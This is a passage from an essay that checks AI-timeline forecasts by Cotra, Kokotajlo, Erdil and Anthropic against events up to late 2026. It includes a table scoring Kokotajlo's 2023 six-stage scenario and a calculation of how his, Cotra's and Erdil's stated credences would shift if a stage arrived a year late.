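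Cotra didn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones, because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI, and because people she respects had told her that her January forecasts were probably too bullish. The first reason is sound, but she could have given it when she published the list. If she had also said in January how much eight successes, or two, would change the 10%, readers could have compared her response with her plan.

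### The 2023 scenario against events

Kokotajlo's six-stage story was about a year faster than his median, so a delay of a year would not by itself have surprised him. The following table compares the story with events up to late 2026.

| Stage | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | Early 2024 | Progress towards it, but slower than the story |
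| 2. A popular general-purpose assistant | Third quarter of 2024 | Over a year late for programmers, and still unclear for everyday errands |
| 3. Decent play in some video games at the first try | Early 2025 | Over a year late, if Pokémon counts |
| 4. A reliable coworker that keeps learning, with claims of doubled productivity | Third quarter of 2025 | The claims came in 2026, but continual learning is doubtful |
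| 5. AI does the research inside its own company | Early 2026 | Partly, and late |
| 6. Superintelligence | Third quarter of 2026 | Did not happen |

In January 2025, Greenblatt looked back on the first two stages and thought they were substantially more bullish than what had happened in 2024, "but not by a huge amount". Kokotajlo said that big new models were arriving more slowly than he had expected, perhaps because developers were running short of training data, but that AI was doing better on tests of agency. He kept his median at 2027. He could reasonably say that the test results offset the fall his 2023 credences implied when no popular assistant appeared, but he gave no figure for either effect.

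Programmers seem to have got the assistant around the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours says that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and completely reversed his opinion two months later. Other users still didn't have the assistant. In August 2026, Cotra thought every component of a party-planning agent seemed to exist, but she hadn't seen an agent plan a party.

The coding agents fit the date in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario better. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he discusses that scenario and recommends concrete stories because people who argue in abstractions often talk past each other. People can still talk past each other about a concrete story, though. For example, a programmer and a parent planning a party could disagree about whether the assistants had arrived.

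Stage 4 has the same problem with three of its requirements. It required claims that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, and by August 2026 surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested an even larger effect. METR's measurements were far lower, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives one reason they had become hard to interpret. Developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much they get done. The stage also required a system that keeps learning from its customers' work, but Patel complained in December 2025 that companies were still training in skills one at a time. Finally, it required a reliable coworker, but 80,000 Hours lists AI's continuing difficulty running a business among the evidence from 2026.

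Whether stage 5 has happened depends on a sentence that Erdil and the others interpreted differently in 2023. The METR researchers who visited Anthropic found that AI was considerably speeding up Anthropic's progress, which fits the story's claim that AI was "heavily automating" research. Their finding doesn't show that AI was doing all the work while people watched. On Erdil's reading, stage 5 hasn't happened, and he has no reason to go to 95%.

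The announced credences don't cover a stage that arrives late, but we can extend them by assuming that each forecaster spread the probability evenly over the months until the end of 2027. Kokotajlo said he would be at 90% for AGI by 2027 if stage 4 happened by the end of September 2025, which left 27 months. If stage 4 arrived a year late, 15 months would remain, and he should then be at 0.9 × 15/27, or 50%. The same calculation gives Cotra 42% and Erdil 17%.

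Kokotajlo's published forecasts in August 2026 were lower than that. He gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and most definitions of AGI are at least as demanding. He may have thought that stage 4 had only partly arrived, or come to expect a longer gap between it and AGI. Either would be reasonable, but nobody can tell which without asking him.

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts in the directions that his 2023 answers implied. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) reports that he and Lifland pushed their dates later during 2025, as the story's stages slipped, and brought them forward again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. But other forecasters made similar changes. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* reports that timelines across the field shortened after OpenAI's o1 and o3 and lengthened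 in the second half of the year. FutureSearch also found that every forecaster in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Following other forecasters would therefore have led to changes in the same directions as following the 2023 credences.

### Anthropic's date of early 2027

Forecasters with short timelines are also tested when a date they have named gets close. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Redwood knew of no other AI company with an official timeline.

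Unlike Chollet's condition, the forecast has both a definition and a deadline. As of late 2026, the deadline hasn't passed, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have changed his own estimate already. FutureSearch lists him among those whose dates moved later between 2025 and 2026, though it warns that some of the forecasters it compares use definitions that only roughly match.

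Revising a forecast before its date arrives is sensible if the intermediate steps are running late. But readers can't tell from a date alone which steps Anthropic expected by the end of 2025, or how far missing them should have delayed the forecast. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, the company could push its date back by six months or by ten years without contradicting what it told the government.
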